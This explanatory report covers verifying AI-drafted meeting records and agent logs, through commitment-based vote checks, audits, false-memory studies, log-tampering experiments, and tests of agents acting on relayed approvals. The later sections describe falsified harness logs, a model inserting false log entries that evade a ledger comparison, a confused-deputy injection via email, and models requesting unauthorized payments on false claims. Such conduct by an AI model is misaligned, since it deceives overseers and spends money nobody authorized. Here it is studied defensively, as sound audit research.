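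Votes scattered through a long transcript are harder to count than items in a row. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) models such counting as N steps that each fail independently with probability γ, so the whole count is right with probability (1 − γ)^N. With a 1% chance of error per answer, a seven-name roll call would come out right 93% of the time. A committee that held 40 such roll calls a year would have only a 6% chance of counting them all correctly.

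Having separate software do the counting instead of the model avoids most of this problem. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that depend on how many different items a long text contains. The model Gemma 4 answered every question correctly when separate software kept an exact count, and 99.2% correctly with a compact approximate count. On a smaller matched set, models given the approximate count were more accurate than when they read the full text directly, by 56 percentage points for Gemma and 63 for Qwen.

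### Counting open votes with ordinary code

For an open vote, the committee can store each member's vote as a separate entry that gives the exact motion, the member's name and one of four values: yes, no, abstain or absent. The clerk enters the votes during the roll call, or members press a button, and ordinary code then counts them.

Suppose members A, C, D and F vote for the grant and B, E and G vote against.

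1. The code checks that each of the seven members has exactly one entry and that nobody marked absent in the attendance list has voted.
2. It counts four yes votes and three no votes.
3. It applies the committee's rule. Four of seven is a simple majority, so the motion passes.
4. It stores "carried, 4–3" and shows all seven names and votes to the members before the meeting moves on.
5. A language model drafts a description of the decision, and the code compares any count in the draft with the stored one.

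If the draft says "approved 5–2, on condition that a survey is done first", the code rejects it because 5–2 does not match 4–3. Checking only that the votes add up to seven would have missed the error. An even safer design has the model leave the count blank for the code to fill in.

The comparison in step 5 cannot find a mistake in the entries themselves, which is why members need to see the list.

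| Error | How it comes to light |
|---|---|
| The summary says 5–2 | The code compares it with the stored count |
| The clerk enters G's "no" as "yes", so the stored count is also 5–2 | G sees the wrong vote beside her name |
| The clerk swaps A's and B's votes, so the count is still 4–3 | A or B sees the wrong vote |
| The clerk enters a vote for an absent member, as the DeKalb minutes allegedly did | The code compares the votes with the attendance list |

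Some councils already keep votes in roughly this form. The City of Westminster's *Vote Tracking* (2026), a sheet from a seven-member council in Colorado, lists every member's vote and the total under each motion. Boston uses AI only to write the items' titles. Its *City Council Roll Call Votes* page has more than 1,100 titles that a Gemini model wrote from information about each item, with a warning that they may contain errors. A bad title could mislead a reader about what the council voted on, but it would not change anyone's vote.

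A public list of votes is an independent check only if it doesn't come from the minutes. Austin, Texas, publishes each council member's votes in a searchable database, but staff update it after the council has approved the minutes, according to the city's *Council Voting History*. If the database takes its votes from the minutes, it could repeat any mistakes in them.

### Checking a secret ballot

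Members cannot check a list of names and votes if the ballot is secret. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes two alternatives. Each voter can confirm that the system collected her ballot, and anyone can confirm that the result matches the collected ballots.

Both checks use a public bulletin board, a log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. *Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) adds that everyone must see the same contents. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show each voter her own ballot and count a different set of ballots. Voters can discover this only by comparing what they see, as with a hash-chained log.

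The board holds a commitment to each vote instead of the vote itself. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the vote, but the voter cannot change what is inside. One common kind, the Pedersen commitment, has the formula

C_i = g^(v_i) h^(r_i)

Here v_i is member i's vote (1 for yes, 0 for no), r_i is a random number that she keeps secret, and g and h are fixed public numbers. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying the commitments adds the exponents:

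C_1 × C_2 × … × C_7 = g^(v_1 + … + v_7) h^(r_1 + … + r_7)

The product is therefore a commitment to the total number of yes votes. Anyone can check an announced total against it without opening any ballots. The table shows the grant vote with g = 2, h = 3 and remainders after division by 23, and only its last column goes on the board.

| Member | Vote | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
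| A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All seven | sum: 4 | sum: 37 | product: 8 |

The counter announces four yes votes and a random total of 37. A checker multiplies the seven commitments and gets 8, then computes 2^4 × 3^37 and also gets 8. If the counter had announced five yes votes with the same random total, the second calculation would have given 16 instead of 8.

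The commitments don't reveal the votes. A's commitment of 3 fits a yes with the random number 5 and a no with the random number 1 equally well.

The numbers in this example are too small to be secure. A dishonest counter could announce five yes votes with a random total of 8, and the check would pass. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody has a practical way to find a false total that passes the check, as long as nobody knows which power of g equals h.

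The formula leaves three practical problems, for which Rojjha and colleagues offer solutions.

- An official who collected all the votes and random numbers would know how everyone voted. Each voter therefore splits her vote into random-looking parts that add up to it, and gives one part to each of several officials, called talliers. The votes stay secret as long as at least one tallier keeps its parts private.
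- A member could commit to 3 instead of 1 and count three times. Each ballot therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof that it contains a permitted vote.
- A member could show her random number to someone else to prove how she voted, which would make it possible to buy or coerce votes. To prevent this, the talliers multiply her commitments by further random powers of h before publishing them. This leaves the vote unchanged, but she no longer knows the full random number.

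This last step lets a dishonest tallier publish a commitment to a different vote. After the tallier publishes the commitment, the voter can either cast the ballot or audit it. If she audits it, the tallier must reveal the added random number so she can check the commitment. The system then discards that ballot and she starts again. The tallier must publish the commitment before learning whether she will audit it. If she audits at random half the time, a single switched ballot has a 50% chance of escaping detection. If twenty ballots are switched and all the voters audit this way, the chance of all twenty escaping detection is about one in a million. This is strong protection in a national election but much weaker in a 4–3 vote, where one switched ballot can reverse the result.

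Other systems encrypt each vote so that the encrypted votes can be combined into an encrypted total. Trustees who each hold part of the key then decrypt only the total. The International Association for Cryptologic Research used Helios, one such system, for its 2025 election. Decryption required all three trustees, and one lost his key, so the association had to void the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Keeler and Smyth describe a scheme in which any three of five trustees can decrypt. The total could still be decrypted if two keys were lost, but three dishonest trustees could read the ballots.

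A seven-member committee may not need computers to check its vote count. *Boardroom Voting* (2020) presents a method for people in one room to hold a secret, checkable vote using specially folded paper ballots. But no method can hide the votes if the committee announces a 7–0 result, because the count reveals how everyone voted. The committee could avoid this by publishing only "carried", with a proof that the result is correct, though its rules may require it to publish the count.

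### Software independence and audits by sampling

Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a general test for voting systems called software independence. A system passes if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still fail, but any failure that changes the outcome must leave evidence.

Members can check an open vote themselves if they see the list of names, since each can recognize a false entry without knowing anything about the code. They can't check an AI notetaker's report of "4–3" if the meeting had no roll call or recording. Hand-marked paper ballots can also be checked, because people can count them again without the scanner. *Software Independence*, a document from the voting-machine maker VotingWorks, relies on this. The company's scanners produce an electronic record of each ballot, which auditors can compare with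 the paper.

Auditors of a large election can often check a random sample instead of every ballot. A risk-limiting audit, which *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) defines formally, sets a maximum chance, called the risk limit, of confirming a wrong result.

Suppose machines report 5,500 votes to 4,500. One misread ballot changes the gap by at most two votes, so for the winner to be wrong, the machines must have misread at least 500 of the 10,000 ballots, or 5%. Auditors can test this by drawing ballots at random and comparing each with its electronic record. If the winner is wrong, the chance that all n ballots match is at most 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at 59 ballots. If the result were 5,050 to 4,950, misreading 0.5% of the ballots could make the winner wrong, and auditors would have to check 598 ballots to get the chance below 5%. If they find mismatches,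 they draw more ballots, and may end up counting all of them by hand.

Sampling does not help with the grant vote, where one wrong ballot would reverse the result. Auditors who checked six of the seven ballots would have a one in seven chance of missing the wrong one. But a council could use sampling to check its AI-assisted minutes. If 59 randomly chosen votes from the year all match the recordings, the council has good evidence that fewer than 5% of its recorded votes are wrong, though it cannot conclude that none are.

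Two records of a vote can differ even when nobody miscounted. *Cast vote records* (2024) compares ballot-level records from the 2020 US election with official results. In two Wisconsin precincts, scanners failed and officials counted by hand, which left no electronic records. Thirteen counties in Colorado and California had removed the choices from some ballot records because so few people used those versions of the ballot that publishing the choices could have revealed how individuals voted.

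### What a correct count does not settle

A proof that seven commitments add up to four doesn't show that the right seven people voted. The bulletin board can reject a second ballot from the same member, but someone has to draw up the list of members and decide whether any of them has a conflict of interest. In a 4–3 vote, disqualifying one supporter would leave a tie. The committee's rules also determine whether four votes are enough and whether several people must approve a payment.

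The count doesn't show what the members voted on either. Suppose one member moves to approve the grant and another proposes the survey condition as an amendment. The committee then votes twice within a few minutes. Evans and colleagues warn that their method cannot link voters to the right motion when a passage describes more than one vote. To avoid this, each stored vote should include the full wording of the motion at the time of the vote, or a hash of that wording.

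A recording can settle a dispute about the wording of a motion. In Vancouver in March 2026, a councillor asked whether the minutes of a February meeting needed correcting. The city clerk reported in Leckovic (2026), *Review of February 24, 2026 Council Meetings Minutes*, that staff had checked the video and found that the minutes recorded the motion correctly, both as submitted and as amended. But if some members thought "a survey" meant a full ecological study and others thought it meant a site visit, neither the video nor the vote count would show which one the committee required.

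Conditions are especially easy to lose because the vote count is the same with or without them. "The committee approved the grant, 4–3" passes every check on the number even if the approval had conditions. Martin and Venugopal list "Approved with conditions" as a possible outcome in their instructions to their model, but they don't ask for the conditions themselves. A vote record could have a separate field for conditions that the clerk must fill in, even if only with "none". The purchasing agent's software could then block payment until the field is filled in and any conditions listed there have been shown to be met.

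## Experiments on whether reviewers and auditors notice a false record

Organizations that let AI draft their records usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. An officer corrects the draft from Minute, a doctor reads the scribe's note, and committee members approve the minutes. Recent experiments have tested how well human and AI reviewers detect errors in records.

### How a wrong summary affects memory

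*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how well AI models summarize a simple event, and then how a wrong summary affects people who saw it. The tests used two short animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips are nearly identical, but one junction has a stop sign and the other has a yield sign.

ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed account of the study, 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. Every summary contained at least seven mistakes, and 60% added something the clip did not show, such as extra vehicles. Two clips and one prompt are too few for a general error rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, old model by the time of the study. Still,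 ChatGPT-5.5 was recent, and even one omission of the collision in its ten summaries would have been surprising.

The memory experiment had 328 participants. Each watched one of the clips, returned 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 questions with two choices each. One question was about which sign the car had approached. Participants whose summary matched the clip answered it correctly 83.6% of the time. Those whose summary had the wrong sign were correct 44.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% of them correctly recalled whether it took place by day or by night.

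Sim and colleagues edited text from the models to put the wrong sign in the summaries. The experiment therefore shows the effect one plausible false detail can have, but provides little evidence about omissions like the missing survey condition. The 39-point gap may also overstate the harm, because an accurate summary may have reminded people of the right sign. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a participant's memory changed, since some participants may have remembered the sign correctly but trusted the text more. This distinction hardly matters for someone approving minutes, because the false detail would stay in either way.

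The effect was the same whether or not participants were told that AI wrote the summary, and regardless of how much they trusted AI, according to 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the study. *First Impressions* (2026) found something similar when people used AI summaries alongside user reviews. Participants said they valued the reviews more, but the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they said it was. A notice that minutes are AI-generated and may contain errors is meant to reduce excessive trust, so it may do little for readers like these, who were already sceptical.

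Human errors can have the same effect. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study by the psychologists Loftus, Miller and Burns, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a car accident and some then received false information about the road sign. Those given false information became less accurate, especially when they received it just before the memory test rather than straight after the slides. Members who read draft minutes shortly before voting on them are therefore at greater risk of being misled than those who read them soon after the meeting, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

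### Two safeguards for AI-written police reports

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether reviewers can resist errors in AI-generated reports. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

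Spearing and colleagues found two safeguards largely effective at reducing the harm. One was active error monitoring, in which participants look for mistakes as they read, and the other was watching body-camera footage of the incident.

Error monitoring requires a reviewer to look for mistakes, not just tick a box. Even a required confirmation, which Ontario's medical scribes lacked, would not make a doctor look for a wrong drug. Monitoring also works only if the reviewer knows what happened. Footage shows what happened, so it is the better safeguard for a supervisor or new committee member who was not there.

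### How far this applies to members approving minutes

The participants in these experiments watched a short clip of an event they had taken no part in. Committee members should be better at noticing a false record, because they argued and voted, may have their own notes, and will probably remember objections they made themselves. They also read the draft in order to correct it.

Other differences make the task harder for members. They may see the draft weeks after the meeting instead of a day or two later, and a meeting contains far more detail than a 25-second clip. The exact wording of a condition is also the kind of detail that people confuse, more like the type of road sign than like whether it was day or night.

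Having several reviewers is of limited help, because a body corrects its minutes by majority vote. Suppose each of seven members has a 44.8% chance of remembering a detail correctly after reading a wrong draft, and that their memories are independent. There is a 98% chance that at least one member remembers correctly, but only a 39% chance that a majority do. Members who remember correctly would therefore often have to persuade a majority who don't. Their memories are also unlikely to be independent, since all seven read the same draft.

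Two changes to the procedure follow from this, though nobody has tested them on minutes. Members could write down what they think the committee decided before they open the draft. When a member disputes a motion, the clerk could also play that part of the recording before anyone votes on the correction.

Asking an AI assistant to settle the dispute could introduce a new error. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) warns about leading questions, giving the example of a witness who saw a knife but remembers a gun after an AI interviewer asks about one. A member who asks "Did we make the survey a condition?" should get the passage from the recording instead of a new summary.

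### Who writes an agent's log

Someone who reviews an agent's work usually has no memory of it and relies on the log, which the harness normally writes. Dai and colleagues examined the value of such a log as evidence. They named their benchmark Hearsay after the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove what it did.

They first audited sixteen frameworks for building or running agents, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. In every one, only the harness wrote the records. Thirteen kept no record that was both designed for an auditor and protected from later changes. The other three kept append-only logs, but the frameworks wrote these themselves, and one added a checksum that it also computed itself.

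AI models did this audit. They read the source code three separate times for each question and had to give a quotation for every verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework with an independently checkable record. People checked some of the audit's other questions, but not the verdicts on independent records. They agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just short of the 80% minimum Dai and colleagues had set. The audit excludes products whose code is not public, such as Claude Code.

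Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain adds by making a coding tool called aider falsify its log while it ran. In 14 runs, it never recorded the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had not written, saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they had passed. The hash chain still verified on all 28 logs, as the proof about sealed logs predicts.

### How well readers spot an altered log

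For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from real software systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs to fix. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, which gave 140 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the logs as examiners.

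With the log, the examiners named the fault in the code in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, in the same order. With only the finished code, none named it in more than 17% of runs.

The examiners were poor at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and state whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87% of its quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check found it for 69%. Gemini marked 96% and the check found 41%, while DeepSeek marked 94% and the check found 48%. Even the check's figures overstate the support, because they count tool outputs that the harness had copied into its own log. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

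Dai and colleagues then altered copies of 115 logs in one place each. They removed an entry, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one), or added one for an event that never happened. An examiner saw one log at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it. Twenty people also did the same task. Each log received three verdicts from them, and the majority decided.

The last column of the table applies the results to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 logs, of which 50 are altered.

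| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Correct flags in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 24 of 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 24 of 214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 of 439 |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% | 18 of 109 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but an auditor who relied on it would investigate about nine clean logs for every altered one. With Claude Sonnet 5, a third of the flags would be correct, but it would miss half of the altered logs. Large alterations were no easier for it to spot than small ones.

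These figures apply to careful tampering. Dai and colleagues repaired their alterations until another copy of Claude Sonnet 5, looking at the original and altered logs side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Clumsier changes would be easier to find. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, and professional auditors might do better than 37%. But more skill would not help auditors detect tampering in a log that reads normally if they have nothing to compare it with.

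Whether a reader noticed a problem also depended on the question. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the false paragraph, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the log was a faithful account, it flagged all 14, probably because the log contained no output from the tests that the paragraph mentioned. Asking directly did not help much with omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek called 11 of 14 honest logs unfaithful, so an auditor could learn nothing from its flags.

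### Comparing the log with a second record

A harness has to send requests to the model, and it has to start programs and change files. Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder at these two points. It keeps a ledger that the harness cannot edit. After a run, ordinary software compares the ledger with the harness's own record.

1. During the run, a program between the harness and the model saves every request and every reply. Another part of the system saves which programs started, how they ended and which files changed.
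2. Afterwards, the software splits the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of text from the agent, one set of instructions to a tool, or one tool output.
3. It looks for each unit of model traffic from the ledger in the log. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
4. It looks for each unit of the log in the ledger. If one has no match, the harness invented or changed it.
5. It ignores a short list of entries that a harness can properly write without sending them to the model, such as the last tool output of a run.

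Suppose the document store returned "No survey on file" and the harness passed that reply to the model, but the purchasing agent's log contains a tool output that reads "Survey completed". Someone reading only the log would have no reason to doubt that entry. Step 3 shows that the real reply is missing from the log, and step 4 shows that "Survey completed" has no match in the ledger.

The comparison caught all 28 logs that aider had falsified. The table shows three harder tests, in which the software checked one log at a time and had no original to compare it with.

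| Logs | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 tests are the better evidence on false alarms, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before those logs existed. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after reading the logs. Without those exemptions, the software would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. Anyone who adopts this method for a new harness will probably get many false alarms until the exemptions are right.

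The software raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but if the logs are independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5% would be consistent with that result. When the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger from a different task, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not too loose to flag anything.

The comparison of the log with the ledger has to be mechanical. When Dai and colleagues gave the AI examiners the ledger along with the log, the examiners named the fault about as often as before on the original 140 runs. Much of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own statements. The ledger proves only that the model made those statements, not that they are true. If the agent falsely reports "Survey reviewed", the sentence will appear in both records and pass the comparison, so someone still has to check whether the agent ever opened the survey.

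### The missing replies in SWE-agent

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool request per reply. When a model sends several, or includes a setting that SWE-agent does not allow, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model to try again. It does not save the rejected reply or the rejection, so the log shows only the second attempt.

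With GPT-5.5, this affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs. The logs lacked 37 (9%) of the 412 tool requests the model had sent. Of the 365 unaltered logs that Dai and colleagues compared with a ledger, 33 had gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

Because the harness had refused these requests, an auditor might not need them to know what the agent did, but would need them to know what it tried to do. If the purchasing agent asked in one reply to pay the grant and open the survey, and then sent only the survey request, a log that left out the refused requests would make the agent look more careful than it was.

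### What the ledger can miss

To look for ways around their own method, Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 logs. The software caught all 65 entries that the model newly wrote but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger at all. An agent could use this trick to log a second check of the survey that never took place.

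The fix allowed each ledger entry to support only one log entry. The software then caught all 50 attempts in the second round, 19 of which reused genuine text. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, while the original rule had flagged none of them.

A harness could also deceive both the model and the log. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to replace the output of a failed test with a pass before the model saw it. The false result then also appeared in the ledger's copy of the model traffic. Exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they end to show whether they succeeded, revealed the deception in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

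Two of those 11 runs ended with the fault still in the code. Given only the log, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly said that the fault remained, but given the ledger as well, it said that the agent had fixed it. Two runs are too few to prove much, but they show how an auditor might trust a false statement more after seeing it in two places.

The ledger records only the exit code of a run's last tool call, not the call's text, because the harness never sends that text back to the model. The software also does not check the harness's own prompts. Whoever operates the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for such changes, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the first GPT-5.5 test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

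The runs lasted at most seven minutes and involved only programming, so performance on long office tasks is unknown. Delay and storage seem to be smaller obstacles. The program that saves the model traffic delayed each call by about a millisecond, and the stored ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked.

### What could serve as a second writer for a meeting

A harness always passes through its two checkpoints, but committee members can agree on something informally, outside a meeting. A committee's closest equivalent to a checkpoint is a formal vote. If the rules give effect only to motions the committee has voted on, a second record of the votes covers every binding decision. Several records could serve as that second record.

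| Second record | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A full recording, which someone outside the clerk's office keeps | A missing or altered motion, condition or vote | Anything inaudible or said while the recorder was off |
| The written motion, which its proposer sends to all members before the vote | A condition that the minutes leave out | Amendments during the meeting |
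| Votes that members enter themselves | A missing motion, a wrong count or a wrong name | What the motion required, unless the entry includes its wording |
| Another company's notetaker, with its own microphone | A decision that only one notetaker recorded | Mistakes that both make |
| A dissenter's notes from the meeting | A missing objection | Whatever she misheard or did not write down |

The recording is the most complete of these, but it still captures events from only one position. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI that analyses police video, points out that checking a claim against a recording shows only whether the recording supports it. The study's footage was noisy, showed events from the officer's viewpoint, and in 24 of 27 cases came from news outlets, which often trim or re-encode what they publish. A committee's recording has similar weaknesses if a single microphone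 sits beside the chair or if some members join by phone.

The same study lists what a person needs to contest an AI-generated claim, including the knowledge that AI generated it, the part of the recording it relies on and the version of the model. Draft minutes could include all three. A time reference beside each motion would let a member hear the original wording in a minute or two. That would make the recording a practical check on the minutes, like the body-camera footage in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues.

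The comparison should run in both directions, as it did for agents. The clerk looks for each recorded vote in the draft minutes to find any that the draft omits, and checks each decision in the minutes against the recorded votes to find any that the committee never made. The first search is quick when members enter their own votes, because nobody has to listen to the whole meeting to learn how many motions there were.

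Exact matching works for names, counts and the wording of a motion, but minutes also contain paraphrases. Deciding whether "approved subject to further work" conveys the survey condition takes judgement, and AI judges of summaries tend to be lenient. Copying each motion into the minutes word for word, as Allen advises, avoids most of these judgements.

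## Experiments on approvals passed along by AI agents

Copying a motion word for word keeps its condition in the minutes, but the purchasing agent may never see the minutes. Suppose another AI agent, which handles the clerk's correspondence, sends the purchasing agent the message "The committee has approved the grant, please pay." The clerk's agent has no vote and no power over the committee's money. Its message is only a report that the committee approved the grant, and that report may be false or incomplete.

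When the clerk's agent reports an approval, the purchasing agent has a reason to check for it, for instance in the committee's decision register or by asking the treasurer, but only the approval itself changes what the purchasing agent may do. If the purchasing agent pays because of the message alone, the clerk's agent has in effect authorized the payment.

A relay without authority can still deliver a real approval. If the clerk's agent forwards the committee's signed decision unchanged, the purchasing agent's software can check the signature, so it doesn't matter who carried the message. But if the clerk's agent rewords the decision, the signature doesn't cover what the purchasing agent reads.

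### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how this can happen with AI agents.

1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read.
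2. One of the emails contains text asking for a payment.
3. The agent hands the request to a second agent that deals with finance, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading.
4. The finance agent orders the payment with a valid credential.
5. The payment service recognizes the credential and pays. It has no way to tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

In the grant case, the notetaker dropped a condition, and the purchasing agent spent the committee's money because of the notetaker's sentence. Nobody planted anything, but the structure is the same, since a system that could not authorize a payment caused another system to make one.

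One remedy is to give the purchasing agent no general power to pay. After each vote, the committee's own system would issue the agent a permission for that payment only. Surapani and colleagues say this approach, known as object capabilities, removes the confused deputy problem by design. None of the frameworks they reviewed enforces it all the way from the user to the final tool.

### OpenAI's guidance to its models

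AI companies also try to train models to recognize who is entitled to instruct them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's. Instructions in tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, and the model should treat them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

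The document also requires an agreed scope for each task, covering what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Only the original user or developer can change the scope, even if a change seems to be in the user's interest. Sub-agents must work within the same limits.

Under these rules, a tool output that reads "approved" cannot authorize a payment outside the agreed scope. But if the treasurer has told the purchasing agent to pay every grant that the minutes list as approved, her authority extends to the minutes, including any mistakes in them. In OpenAI's example, a user tells an assistant to follow the instructions on a company web page, and those instructions turn out to weaken account security. The assistant should check with the user before it acts. A model has less reason to stop when it reads "The committee approved the grant," because that looks routine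 rather than suspicious.

A message's authority also depends on how the developer's software labels it. The label for user messages is partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If the software passes on the message from the clerk's agent under that label without marking it as quoted text, the model may treat it as the user's own instruction.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. Surapani and colleagues argue that training of this kind makes unauthorized requests rarer but does not guarantee that they won't happen, so software outside the model should make the final decision.

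### The authority cut

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between who may send messages to whom, who may sign an approval, and who may request the action. Permission to do one does not imply permission to do the others. In the grant case, the clerk's agent may send messages, the chair and treasurer may sign, and the purchasing agent may request the payment.

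To describe how well a signing rule resists dishonesty, they define the authority cut. This is the smallest number of signers who could together produce a valid authorization for a false claim:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q whose signatures are enough to authorize action x

| Signing rule | Smallest groups that can authorize a payment | Authority cut |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer alone | treasurer | 1 |
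| The chair and the treasurer together | chair + treasurer | 2 |
| Any two of the chair, treasurer and clerk | chair + treasurer, chair + clerk, treasurer + clerk | 2 |

The last two rules have the same cut, but the two-of-three rule is less safe because an attacker who needs two signatures can choose from three pairs of signers instead of one. Its advantage is that the committee can still pay if one signer is ill.

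The number is correct only if each signer controls a separate key that nobody else can use. If the treasurer keeps the chair's key on her laptop, one stolen laptop is enough, even if the rule requires both of them to sign.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that honest signers never sign a false claim without support for it. That assumption is doubtful when an AI drafts the record. The chair and the treasurer could both read "The committee approved the grant" and sign in good faith, giving an incomplete claim two valid signatures. A second signer guards against the notetaker's mistakes only if she checks the decision against something other than the notetaker's summary.

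### What models requested and what the software allowed

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on simulated tasks such as paying a $100 expense claim. Each task included a message saying the request had been approved, which was true in one version and false in the other. The model saw the same text in both versions and could not check whether the approval was real. The test therefore measures how readily a model acts on a reported approval, not how well it detects a false one.

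In one experiment, the claim was false and the proof of authorization was invalid. The model could request the payment, choose a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Ordinary software then checked the proof before carrying out any payment.

| Model | Requested the action | Software carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
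| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because the researchers wrote the software to reject every invalid proof. They hold only if all payments have to pass through the check. The contrast between the columns is more informative, because Llama asked for an unauthorized payment in more than half of the cases, yet someone who looked only at completed payments would think it was as careful as Claude. A log has to include refused requests to show this difference, and SWE-agent's logs left them out.

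The models made 257 such requests. After each refusal, the researchers gave the model the official status of the claim, and it then chose a safe step every time. Refusing a request and supplying the correct record may therefore be enough to get an agent to act safely, at least in short tasks like these.

The software checks who signed a claim but not whether the claim is true, so it has no protection against a false claim with valid signatures. A separate test on 80 tasks confirmed this. Llama never acted on a false claim when the number of dishonest signers was below the authority cut. When the number reached the cut, Llama requested the action and the software carried it out every time. Llama was the only model in this test because the other candidates failed a preliminary check that partly depended on how they behaved, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

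### Effects of rewriting and of identity labels

Relays can change an approval on its way to the agent that acts on it. Zhu and colleagues studied this by sending messages through different arrangements of agents. They compared two arrangements, routes A and D, under the same signing rule, first with an identical final message on both routes and then with relays that could rewrite it. The table shows the percentage of false claims that led to a completed action on route D minus the percentage on route A.

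| Model that acted on the message | Identical final message | Relays could rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | −33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 |

When the message stayed identical, the route it took made almost no difference. When relays could rewrite the message, the route mattered a great deal for two of the models and hardly at all for the others. Each large effect appeared in at most two models, and the routes differed in several ways, so the results don't support a general rule about which route is safest. Still, a company that tests its agents with fixed messages may misjudge how they behave when other agents paraphrase.

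In another test, the researchers varied what the message showed about its sender. Claude never acted on the claim. Llama acted on about 98% of false claims whether the message was unsigned, used authoritative language or came with a verified identity, but on 47% when the sender's credentials were out of date or did not cover the action. Nemotron acted on half of the unsigned claims, none of those with a verified identity, and 83% of those with irrelevant technical details.

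Each model treated true and false claims almost alike because they looked the same. The labels changed how willing the models were to act, sometimes in ways that make no sense. A developer therefore can't assume that a "verified sender" label will make an agent more careful or more accurate.

All of these tasks are synthetic, and the models are no longer the newest. The experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in working systems.

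### Binding an approval to its exact effect

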